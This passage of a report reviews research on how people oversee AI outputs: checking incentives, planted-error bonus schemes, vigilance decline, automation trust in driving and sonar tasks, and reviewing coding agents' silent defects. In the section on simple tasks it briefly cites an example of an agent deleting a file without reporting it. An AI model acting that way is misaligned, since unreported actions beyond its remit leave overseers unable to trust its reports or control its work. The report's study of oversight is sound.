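Here p is the system's error rate, q is the chance that checking corrects a wrong output, B is the bonus for a right final answer, and c is the amount of money a check costs (not the criterion in a detection task). When the system is right, the supervisor earns the bonus without checking, so a check adds to their earnings only when the system is wrong and they correct it, which happens with probability p × q.

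Suppose a recount costs the supervisor 6p and corrects nine wrong totals in ten, and each correct final total earns 50p. If the automated counter has an error rate of 10 percent, a recount earns an extra 4.5p on average, less than its 6p cost, so the supervisor should accept the counter's total. At an error rate of 20 percent, a recount earns an extra 9p on average and is worth doing. The break-even error rate is 0.06 / (0.9 × 0.50), or about 13 percent.

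This rule assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If it does so for a share f of the system's right outputs, the average gain falls to

[p × q − (1 − p) × f] × B.

If a supervisor always replaces the program's total with a count that is right 95 percent of the time, q is 0.95 and f is 0.05. The formula is then equivalent to the rule Holstein and colleagues derived, where B is the reward plus the penalty. Spoiled answers matter more as the system improves. With an error rate of 1 percent and a q of 0.9, spoiling one right total in a hundred cancels the benefit of checking, and no bonus can make checking worthwhile. Supervisors can avoid most spoiled answers by counting again whenever their total differs from the program's, so the examples below leave f out.

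### Why more reliable systems get less checking

The smallest bonus that makes a check worthwhile is c / (p × q). With a cost of 6p and q at 0.9, it rises quickly as the program improves:

| Error rate | Smallest bonus | Average pay per grid with checking | Average pay per grid without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £0.33 | £0.33 | £0.27 |
| 10% | £0.67 | £0.66 | £0.60 |
| 1% | £6.67 | £6.66 | £6.60 |
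| 0.1% | £66.67 | £66.66 | £66.60 |

Checking always earns the supervisor 6p more, which just covers the effort. But as the program improves, the employer pays more for right answers that the supervisor did nothing to produce. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar free-riding effect in investment projects, where better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks.

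Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company may rationally delay adopting a better system, go without human checks and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

A less reliable system can be the better choice, as the recounting example shows. With a bonus of 50p and an error rate of 20 percent, the supervisor checks every grid, and 98 percent of final totals are right. If the error rate falls to 10 percent and the bonus stays the same, the supervisor stops checking, and only 90 percent are right. Without checking, the program would need an error rate below 2 percent to produce more accurate totals than the checked system.

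Despite the paradox, the checks themselves can be worth their cost. At an error rate of 1 percent, a supervisor who recounts 1,000 grids corrects about nine errors, with effort worth £60. If each error would have cost the employer £100, the recounts save about £900. But a bonus large enough to motivate the supervisor to do the recounts would cost the employer about £6,660.

This gap depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. In principle, the employer could pay 7p per grid and deduct £6.67 for each wrong final total. Checking would again only just be worthwhile, and the average cost would be little more than 6p per grid. But one missed error would cancel the pay for about 95 grids, and few people would accept such a job.

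The Wharton summary also suggests a better remedy, which is to use systems that fail predictably. Suppose the counter is wrong on 1 percent of grids, but all its errors fall within the 5 percent of grids it marks as uncertain. It is then wrong on 20 percent of the marked grids, so a 50p bonus is enough to make those worth checking. The supervisor can safely accept the rest.

### Paying people to find planted errors

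*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version of the paradox. If workers care only about average earnings and effort, and each correct answer earns a fixed amount, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Random spot checks don't solve this, because a supervisor who never checks will still pass 99 percent of the spot checks when the error rate is 1 percent.

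The researchers also consider more complicated rules that pay according to which final answers are right. They conclude that pay must still grow without limit as the error rate, p, approaches zero. But the minimum they derive rises only with the logarithm of 1/p, at least for workers who are indifferent to risk. If the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, 1/p rises a hundredfold, while its logarithm triples.

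A more complicated rule, such as a bonus for a whole batch, can cost the employer much less. Suppose the counter has an error rate of 1 percent and the employer pays only if all 100 totals in a batch are right. A supervisor who checks every grid has about a 90 percent chance of earning the bonus, compared with about 37 percent for one who checks none. A bonus of £11.14 then makes checking worthwhile and costs the employer about 10p per grid instead of £6.66. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the cost rises to about 70p per grid, unless the employer uses larger batches. But in a larger batch more money depends on a single mistake, and a supervisor who suspects they have already made one has little reason to continue. The employer also needs to know the right total for every grid.

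Yin and colleagues instead propose paying supervisors to correct planted errors. The employer secretly makes the system's output wrong on a random share of tasks, ρ, for which the right answer is already known. Supervisors earn a bonus, b, each time they correct a planted error. Checking is worthwhile when ρ × q × b exceeds c, regardless of the system's own error rate.

If 5 percent of the grids contain planted errors, a bonus of about £1.33 covers the 6p cost of each recount. The employer pays 6p per grid on average, because a supervisor who accepts everything earns nothing from the planted errors. For 1,000 grids, the employer pays £60 instead of £6,660, but also has to prepare the planted errors and gets no useful work from those grids.

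Supervisors must not be able to recognise a planted error without checking. The researchers suggest making these errors by altering a correct output or reusing a mistake that someone has already corrected. Altered outputs are easier to make in large numbers, but they may not resemble the system's own mistakes. If the planted errors change a total by 60 and the system's real mistakes change it by one, a supervisor can earn every bonus by glancing at the totals and still miss the real mistakes.

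Planting errors also raises the share of totals on the screen that are wrong, in this example from 1 percent to nearly 6 percent. People in detection tasks respond more readily when targets are more frequent, so planted errors might improve detection even without a bonus. An experimenter should therefore include a group that sees the planted errors but earns nothing extra for correcting them.

The method keeps the price of checking steady, but it can't make checking more useful. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, correcting one real error takes about £70 worth of effort. An employer who would lose only £20 from the error should leave it uncorrected.

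The evidence for the method comes from mathematical proofs and simulations, without human participants. The researchers simulated people labelling data with an AI's help, using a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election and a dataset on proteins. To reach the same precision as three other methods, theirs needed about 80 percent less money with the survey and about 70 percent less with the proteins. The simulated workers knew the error rate, the share of planted errors and the bonus, and always chose the most profitable level of effort. Real supervisors may misjudge the odds, dislike being tricked or learn to spot the planted errors, so the savings in practice could be much smaller.

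### Making checks easier or harder

The rule also predicts that people will check more when checking is easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in their maze experiments. Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path to it highlighted on the maze. Wrong paths crossed a wall, so these participants could check a suggestion by following the highlighted path instead of solving the maze.

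In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no clear difference in the easy and medium mazes. In the hard ones, it reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by an estimated 1.74 (95 percent interval 0.89 to 2.76). These figures appear to be log-odds. If so, someone who would accept 60 percent of wrong suggestions without the path would accept about 21 percent with it (interval about 9 to 38 percent). This fits the rule, because a highlighted path saves little work in an easy maze.

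The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". Participants accepted more wrong suggestions with the written directions than with the highlighted path, with an estimated difference of 1.63 in both the medium and the hard mazes. The written directions were no better than no explanation, probably because following them took so much work. The researchers recruited 170 new people for the written directions and compared them with participants from the first study. They didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the result.

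In an exploratory study, the researchers made errors obvious by turning the highlighted path blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw these paths accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw only about three wrong suggestions, but we would expect this result when checking takes almost no effort. The result would be hard to reproduce with a real system, because an AI that could locate its own mistake could usually avoid it.

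The last study used effort discounting to measure how much 76 people valued the explanations. They valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder. This supports the other studies with evidence that doesn't rest on acceptance rates alone.

Beck and colleagues varied the effort of rejecting an output rather than of checking it, by requiring only half their participants to correct the emissions figures they called wrong. The researchers scored the last seven of the ten tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones.

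The people who had to enter corrections missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the others. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people's criterion for flagging an error stricter. It may have discouraged them from rejecting a figure on a hunch, since they would then have to find the right one. The researchers suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

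Participants with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors, raised more false alarms and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven figures were wrong, and a readiness to reject is more useful when errors are common. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70 percent of wrong figures and 25 percent of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 60 and 15 percent. With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptic would judge 72 percent correctly and the enthusiast 71 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, the sceptic would judge 75 percent correctly and the enthusiast 85 percent. An employer who hired sceptics because of this experiment might therefore end up with more mistakes, at least if nobody reviewed the rejected figures.

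The experiment also shows that q depends on the kind of error. Participants caught 82 percent of figures with a wrong or misspelled value and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those that broke a rule about which emissions count. If a supervisor can catch at most 31 percent of errors, then with a 50p bonus and a cost of 6p, the break-even error rate rises from 13 to 39 percent. Training people to recognise rule-breaking figures might increase checking more than a modest pay rise would.

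### Paying more for right answers

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the bonus in their fourth study, in which 114 people solved hard mazes for 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate, with an estimated difference of 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46). If this estimate is in log-odds, it would mean a fall from 60 to about 37 percent. The highlighted path, which made checking easier, had a larger effect (2.47) than the fiftyfold increase in the bonus.

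Participants faced only about two wrong suggestions at each rate. The researchers had everyone experience both rates because people judge money by comparison. But as in the slider experiments, people who see both a high and a low rate may respond more strongly than people who see only one. A supervisor whose bonus has always been 50 cents might check less than these participants did.

Beck and colleagues found that paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. They offered half their participants a 75p bonus for being among the most accurate 10 percent. The bonus averaged 7.5p per person, or less than 1p for each of the ten tables, although someone close to the cutoff had more to gain from a correct answer. Participants spent 55 seconds on a typical table, so it isn't surprising that such a small incentive had little effect. The researchers also suggest that people may already have been trying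 their best, in which case a larger bonus wouldn't have helped either.

Who earns a bonus, and for what, can matter as much as its size. Holstein and colleagues compared three schemes with 180 participants, each with a maximum of £1.80 for classifying 30 images:

| Scheme | Any correct answer | Extra for solving an image independently and correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | Nothing |
| Static bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
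| Dynamic bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI had low confidence |

The dynamic bonus reduced the acceptance of wrong advice and improved final accuracy. The static bonus encouraged people to put the extra money ahead of accuracy. Participants could claim the bonus even if their answer matched the AI's, so they could choose "solve" and enter the AI's answer. If the AI was right 90 percent of the time, this would earn 5.4p per image on average, compared with 2.7p for openly accepting its advice.

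The same trick works with the dynamic bonus, but only on images where the AI is unsure, and it earns less on those because the AI is wrong more often. The dynamic bonus also follows the checking rule more closely, since it pays for effort where errors are likely. The researchers chose the images so that people had an advantage over the AI on ten of the 30, which left plenty of errors for a careful participant to correct. We don't know whether the dynamic bonus would work as well with a system that people can rarely improve on.

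### When the AI is confident

If a system's confidence scores are accurate, a supervisor can apply the checking rule to each output. With a 50p bonus and a 6p cost per check, they should check answers with less than about 87 percent confidence. They should accept an answer with 95 percent confidence, because it has only a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines how people respond to such scores. Online participants decided whether statements were true or false and earned money for accuracy. An AI based on GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The version dated August 2026 has the fullest report of the experiment.

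Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the rule predicts, but they still gave its answers too little weight. They would have been more accurate on those statements if they had always followed the AI. Someone who always follows the AI when it is 95 percent sure will be right 95 percent of the time, and sometimes overriding it on a hunch will lower that accuracy.

The researchers compared answers with and without AI estimates to find out why. They concluded that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimates but too much weight to their own impressions. At least 7.7 percent of participants' mistakes came from combining the two sources badly. The reduction in effort only slightly affected how much participants knew about a statement. This conclusion depends on assumptions, including that all participants combine information in the same way, so it describes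 the average participant better than it describes any one person.

According to the researchers' analysis, the best design let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and had people decide the rest with the AI's estimate shown. Hiding the estimate made almost no difference to accuracy on the statements people decided. A second round of the experiment tested five designs, and their accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the researchers' predictions.

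The researchers also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best design would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though a smaller one than before, but it would be barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. This suggests that people may soon add little to accuracy in tasks like this one. But the analysis counts every mistake equally, and an employer who worries about a few very serious mistakes may still want people to check answers in which the AI is confident.

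### Too much effort or too much trust?

A supervisor acts on the error rate they believe the AI has, which may differ from the real one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes this difference in a model of how workers divide their effort. In that model, whether a better AI improves joint performance depends partly on how workers misjudge its abilities.

Suppose the automated counter is wrong 20 percent of the time and two supervisors accept all its totals. They earn 50p for each correct total and would fix 90 percent of the errors if they checked. One knows the error rate but dislikes counting enough to give up 12p to avoid each recount. A recount would add only 9p to their earnings on average, so accepting the totals is a sensible choice. The other would give up only 6p to avoid a recount but believes the error rate is 5 percent. This supervisor expects a recount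 to add about 2p when it would add 9p, so their trust in the program is mistaken.

Both supervisors miss every error, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by miss rate, but can by giving them the true error rate. The supervisor who trusted the program too much should then start to check, while the one who dislikes counting should carry on accepting its totals. Raising the bonus is less informative. At £1 per right total, the supervisor who dislikes counting would start to check, because a recount now gains 18p. The other would still expect a recount to gain only 4.5p, and would keep accepting the totals. At £1.50, both would check.

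At least some participants in the fourth maze study could catch more errors when they had a reason to. This doesn't settle whether participants trusted the AI too much, because higher pay can persuade people to check its answers regardless of whether their beliefs about it are accurate. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, but participants could learn something about it during practice, when the AI was wrong on one maze in five and they received feedback on their answers.

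Beck and colleagues tried to change participants' beliefs about the AI by making its first three figures either all right or all wrong. This had no clear effect on the remaining seven tables. Participants may have judged each figure separately, or they may have arrived with firm opinions about AI. Some may also have missed the early errors and so had no reason to become suspicious. Telling participants the error rate or marking their early answers would be a better way to test the effect of trust.

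A supervisor may also check an output and then trust the AI over their own work. For example, they might count 74 zeros, see the program's total of 73 and submit 73. Making recounts easier or better paid won't help much here, because the supervisor has already made the effort to count. They may even be right to accept the program's total, if it is more accurate than their own.

The following data help to separate these explanations:

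| What the experimenter records | Checking costs too much | Supervisor overestimates the system | Supervisor checks, then defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's estimate of the error rate | About right | Too low | Often too low |
| Recounts before accepting | Few | Few | Many |
| After learning the true error rate | Little change | More recounts | More corrections |
| After checks become much easier | More recounts | More recounts if the expected gain now exceeds the cost | Little change |

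Experimenters should ask for the estimates before and after the task, and pay for accurate ones. They should also ask supervisors how often their own recounts are right, as Chupak and colleagues do in their counting experiment, because people who underestimate their ability have less reason to check.

Recording the recounts is harder. Time is an unreliable measure, because Beck and colleagues found that participants spent almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on right ones, and as long on tables they misjudged as on those they judged correctly. In the recounting task, the experimenter could hide the grid until the supervisor clicks to see it, and provide a box for entering a count before choosing a final total. The click shows that the supervisor opened the grid, and a count of 74 followed by a final answer of 73 shows that they deferred to the program.

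## How far laboratory results apply to real oversight

An experimenter who runs the recounting task knows which totals are wrong and whether the supervisor opened the grid, but a manager in a control room or a software company usually knows neither. Laboratories also differ from workplaces in other ways that affect how many errors people catch. The last column of the table shows how each difference probably distorts the share of errors caught in an experiment, compared with the share caught at work.

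| Feature | Typical experiment | Many real jobs | Share caught in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5 percent or more | Far lower | Too high |
| Length of the watch | An hour or less | Whole shifts, day after day | Too high |
| Stakes | Small payments | Accidents, losses, careers | Too low |
| Skill | Students or online workers | Trained staff | Too low |
| Feedback | Common, at least in practice | Late or absent | Too high |
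| Competing work | None | Several duties at once | Too high |
| Visibility of the error | Anyone who checks will see it | Only some checks reveal it | Too high |

Nobody can combine the differences between laboratory and real oversight into a single correction, because their sizes are mostly unknown and some of them depend on each other. These differences also distort the price people put on checking. A student who prices 30 recounts after a short practice may ask for too little because they haven't worked a six-hour shift, or may ask for more than a professional who counts twice as fast.

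### Rare errors

Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, had 24 people watch simulated internet traffic for signs of an attack for 40 minutes. The screen showed columns of internet addresses, each with a two-digit port number. New entries appeared at the top 8 or 16 times a minute, and participants pressed a key if a new entry matched one lower in the same column. Six people worked under each combination of speed and target rate:

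| Updates per minute | Updates with a match | Detected in first ten minutes | Detected in last ten minutes | Detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 80% | 89% |
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 75% | 89% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 44% | 56% |

At the faster speed, the detection rate was 21 percentage points lower for people who saw rare matches than for those who saw more frequent ones, but rarity made no overall difference at the slower speed. The statistical test of this difference between speeds fell just short of significance. The researchers think that real attacks make up far less than 5 percent of what cyber-defenders see, so detection at a busy site is probably worse than in any row of the table, though two target rates aren't enough to predict how much worse.

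Rare targets also make results less precise. In the slow group with rare matches, each person saw only four matches every ten minutes. The group's detection rate fell from 96 percent in the third period to 75 percent in the fourth, a difference of five misses among six people.

In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had people monitor an automated system that failed only once. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session or if they had other tasks to do. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also used a single unannounced failure, but gave people longer to get used to a reliable system. The 45 participants drove a simulated city route for 25 minutes on each of five days, in a car that steered and braked by itself. About 19 minutes into the last drive, the car did not slow down for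 a 10 km/h sign and headed for a construction barrier, while the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

Thirty-four of the 45 drivers reacted only after they had passed the sign. Twelve came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the barrier, and three of those hit it. Yet the car warned drivers whenever they looked away from the road for more than five seconds, which is more help than most supervisors get. Each driver faced only one failure, so the estimated collision rate is imprecise. Three collisions among 45 drivers is about 7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 18 percent.

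### Long watches and trained supervisors

Across the four groups in the cyber-defence task, detection averaged 80, 81 and 80 percent in the first three ten-minute periods and 69 percent in the last. A half-hour experiment would have found no decline. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) notes that controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours and that real fatigue builds up over several days and nights. Most of the simulator studies it reviews tried to produce this fatigue in one session.

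A longer experiment doesn't always find a larger decline, though. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 military personnel awake for about 24 hours. All had formal training in searching sonar images of the sea floor for threats. They did four simulated searches, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., half past midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. In three of them, software circled possible targets, making some false alarms and missing some targets, as the software in service does. Each person did one of the first two searches without it. The results with the software were as follows:

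| | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1 to 9) | About 4 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Main targets found | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Detection held up although participants were struggling to stay awake by the end. The results don't show that the software was responsible, because rested participants found 79 percent of targets with or without it, and nobody searched without it when tired. An earlier study by the same team found that trained personnel also kept up their performance through the night without such help. Smith and colleagues think expertise and learning are more likely explanations. The shorter search times fit this, since practice may have made up for fatigue.

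Participants became more confident in their false alarms but not in their correct detections, so their confidence ratings became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In real missions, these ratings help determine which equipment the navy sends to confirm or neutralise a threat, so the change matters even if detection stays the same. Participants also trusted the software less when they were tired, but by then they had used it more, so fatigue may not be the reason.

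These results suggest that experiments with students may exaggerate how much fatigue harms detection by trained supervisors. However, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand their work to AI systems gradually lose the skills they need to oversee those systems. They draw on workers' accounts and on studies of automation in several fields. An experiment that lasts an hour or a day can't test this claim.

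### Stakes, feedback and other duties

Larger bonuses led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the maze experiments, so people whose careers could end over a missed error would presumably check more than students with a few pence at stake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment on overseeing agents that write code, one participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem to need as much effort. But low stakes may represent routine office work quite well. The study also included interviews with 12 regular users of AI, who described checking less carefully when the work was unimportant or they were short of time.

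Participants may also monitor more carefully because someone is watching them. Nkusi and colleagues reminded drivers before every trip that they had to monitor the car, and tracked their eyes with cameras. In the group whose car had worked perfectly, glances away from the road seemed to get longer over the first four drives, then shorter again in the fifth. The researchers suggest that drivers expected something unusual in their last session, which drivers on an ordinary commute would have no reason to expect.

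Laboratory participants also have the advantage of feedback. In the cyber-defence task, they first practised for 15 minutes while a recorded voice announced their hits, misses and false alarms. Real cyber-defenders pass suspicious traffic on to another team and seldom learn the outcome, and a successful attack may leave no trace.

Feedback about a system's weaknesses may matter as much as feedback about one's own mistakes. In every drive, 23 of the drivers received five requests to take over, each four seconds before the automation switched off. These drivers reacted faster to the unannounced failure at the end. Four of them came within 1.5 seconds of the barrier, compared with 8 of the 22 drivers who had received no requests. However, the researchers ran the two groups months apart instead of assigning people at random, and the group that received requests already trusted the car less before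 the first drive. The requests may therefore explain only part of the difference.

Drivers had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach, and they looked away from the road about 20 percent of the time. That share stayed level over the five drives, perhaps because the gaze warnings limited it. People who supervise AI agents often have no such limit. One interviewee described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked. Users also face a less obvious distraction, according to Mitchell and colleagues, because they have to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions and judging whether each step is safe. An experiment in which checking is the only task omits this distraction and probably overestimates how many errors people would catch in practice.

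### Evidence from real work

All the results described so far, including those with trained personnel, come from laboratories and simulators. Field data are scarcer, but Nkusi and colleagues cite four-week trials on motorways and similar roads in which drivers using partial automation became more likely to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel as the weeks passed. This agrees with the longer glances in the simulator. However, the cars had 2017 systems, which monitored drivers differently from newer ones.

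Aich and colleagues reviewed 34 studies on measuring or predicting loss of vigilance in air traffic control. Four used data from real shifts or similarly realistic settings, and one of these linked controllers' alertness to recorded incidents and traffic volumes. Twenty of the 34 built models to recognise states such as fatigue or lost vigilance from brain activity, eye movements or other signals. None used data from live operations to test a model that predicts vigilance.

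Models for detecting lost vigilance had reported accuracies of 64 to 100 percent, but most researchers trained and tested their models on the same small group of people. The lowest accuracy came from a model that had to work across different tasks. This was a single study of 14 people, but it suggests that signs of lost vigilance in one laboratory task may not be reliable in another, let alone in a control room.

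Field data are hard to collect partly because logs record when a controller responded late, but not where the controller's attention was in the seconds before. The review also lists reasons to expect different results in a control room, where controllers answer for their mistakes, work among radio chatter, face unpredictable traffic, use different equipment and build up fatigue over many shifts. Accountability might increase their attention and fatigue might reduce it, so even the overall direction of the difference is uncertain.

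### When the system gets worse

A supervisor may also need to notice when a system starts making more errors, for instance after a software update. This is different from catching a single wrong output, because even a reliable system makes some mistakes. In a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues, 60 participants used a decision aid that was initially right 75 or 90 percent of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percent without warning, and participants reported when they thought it had failed.

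*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses the first reports from that experiment. It estimates the loss of reliability at which a participant had a 50 percent chance of reporting a failure within 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 trials. The required loss shrank as the number of trials grew. From about the middle of the session, it was larger for the aid that had started at 90 percent.

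The effect of the number of trials is partly built into the measure, which counts everyone who has reported a failure by a given trial. That share can only grow, even if some people are guessing. When the aid started out better, participants needed a larger loss of accuracy before they reported it, although going by the error counts alone, the same loss should be easier to notice in a better aid. Over 100 outputs, a fall from 90 to 85 percent accuracy raises the number of errors from 10, give or take 3, to about 15. A fall from 75 to 70 percent raises it from 25, give or take 4, to about 30.

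Their reports also rose more steeply with the size of the loss when the aid had started at 90 percent. We would expect both findings if participants could more easily tell a good aid from a failing one at 90 percent, but needed more evidence before calling it a failure. A good record may therefore make people slow to suspect a problem they are able to detect.

Skipping checks does more harm if the automated counter's error rate can rise, because the supervisor may not notice. Suppose the rate goes from 10 to 15 percent. A supervisor who recounts all of 100 grids will find about 15 errors instead of 10. One who recounts every third grid will find about five instead of three. That difference could easily be chance, so it gives the supervisor little reason to start checking more.

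### Errors that a check may not reveal

Defects in software are often harder to expose than a wrong total for a grid, which almost anyone can find by recounting, or a barrier on the road, which a driver will see by looking. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* each asked an AI agent to write six short Python functions. Two functions were correct, two had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and two had a defect that the check missed. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

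Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39 percent. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. A participant who tested a charge with an equal refund would see the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

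| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. An experimenter who recorded only whether people checked would have found that they did so 92 percent of the time, and would have missed the largest drop, which was between doing any check and doing a relevant one. Participants also didn't realise what they had missed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

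Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. The longer time includes repairing the code and testing it again, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped. Programming skill seems to have mattered, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17 percent.

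The experiment may still overestimate how well people oversee coding agents at work. Four of the six functions started out wrong, and participants saw their results after the first three. They then fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. Some of this improvement may come from practice, but one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

In the checking rule, q is the chance that a check corrects a wrong output. It was about 0.9 for a recount, but it may be close to zero for someone who reruns the supplied example, and that person may not realize this. A counting task can therefore measure whether people are willing to check, but not whether they know what to check. Beck and colleagues came closer to measuring that knowledge, because some of their emissions figures were wrong only under a rule that many participants didn't apply.

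An experimenter could build a simple version of this problem into the recounting task. The program would list a count for each of the 15 rows and make mistakes only in the bottom row, and the supervisor would have time to recount only one row. Someone who picks a row at random would find a mistake one time in 15, with the same effort as someone who knows where to look. If the experimenter told only half the participants about the bottom row, the difference between the groups would show how much that knowledge improves detection when effort is equal.

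### The case for simple tasks

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, criticise research on overseeing AI for being largely theoretical or relying on "mostly artificial verification tasks using proxy measures". They interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four kinds of oversight. Developers restricted in advance what an agent could do, planned the work with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. The recounting task represents only the review. Detection tasks resemble watching an agent work, but none of the counting or detection tasks in this report resembles the planning.

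Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so the mix may differ elsewhere. But it is hard to dispute that oversight involves more than reviewing results. Mitchell and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the interviews, argue that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch an agent's errors. For example, an agent might delete a file without reporting it and still give a correct answer.

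Simple tasks leave out parts of real oversight so that researchers can measure what remains. In most workplaces, a researcher can count the errors that supervisors catch but not the ones they miss. A team that catches 40 errors in a month may have caught nearly all of them or only a tenth. Interviews can't establish how many were missed, because people may be confident about work that contains a defect. When participants count digits in a grid of zeros and ones, the experimenter knows the right total and can count every miss.

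The experimenter also controls how often errors occur, which makes some questions practical to study. To see how supervisors handle 100 wrong totals at an error rate of 10 percent, an experimenter needs about 1,000 grids, or 14 hours of recounting at the Bonn students' pace. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the same number of wrong totals requires 100,000 grids and nearly 1,400 hours. An experimenter can also change the error rate while keeping the pay, the grids and the instructions the same. When a company replaces one AI system with another, the error rate, the kinds of error and the staff's expectations may all change together.

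Most importantly, a simple task separates the cost of effort from a lack of skill. A programmer who misses a silent defect may have been unwilling to test the code, not known what to test or misread the result. A supervisor who accepts a wrong total without opening the grid knows how to check it, so the reason must be the effort, the pay or trust in the program. A price for checks in a programming task would also include an unknown amount for not knowing what to do.

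The interviews support the idea behind these experiments, that people weigh the effort of a check against what they think it will achieve. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers aimed for efficient oversight rather than perfect oversight, and that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The interviews show which shortcuts experienced people take, while an artificial task can measure how much effort a shortcut has to save before people take it. To find out how many defects a particular team misses, a researcher would have to plant known defects in that team's own work, much as Yin and colleagues propose for paying supervisors.

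### Which results carry over

Findings about the direction of an effect are the most likely to hold in real jobs. In both the driving and the coding experiments, people seemed more alert after they had seen the system fail. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the pattern is real, this alertness would fade quickly in a job where the system is nearly always right.

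Whether detection declines over time can depend on who is monitoring. Detection fell within 40 minutes in the cyber-defence task, where participants had 15 minutes of training, but did not fall over 24 hours among the trained sonar operators. A laboratory finding is therefore safest to apply to real oversight when the workers have similar skills to the participants and the same reason to become less attentive.

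The rank order of conditions is less likely to carry over to real oversight. In the cyber-defence task, an experimenter who used only the slower speed would have concluded that rare and frequent attacks are equally easy to detect, which would be wrong at a busy site. Two designs for a supervisor's screen could also look equally good in a slow experiment if one is better only when outputs arrive quickly. The rank order of individual people is even less likely to carry over. Someone who asks for little payment to do a recounting task may still supervise a coding agent poorly if they can't program.

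Magnitudes are the laboratory results that carry over least to real oversight. Detection ranged from 56 to 89 percent across the four versions of the cyber-defence task, and the share of silent defects fixed ranged from 8 to 75 percent across the six programming tasks. With this much variation within one experiment, a single figure from it can't predict performance in a workplace. People responded much less to unexpected pay in ordinary weeks than in the emoji task, which suggests that amounts of money have the same problem. A price of 6p per recount is useful for comparing two versions of the recounting task, but an employer setting a bonus would do better to offer supervisors a price list for the checks they actually do.
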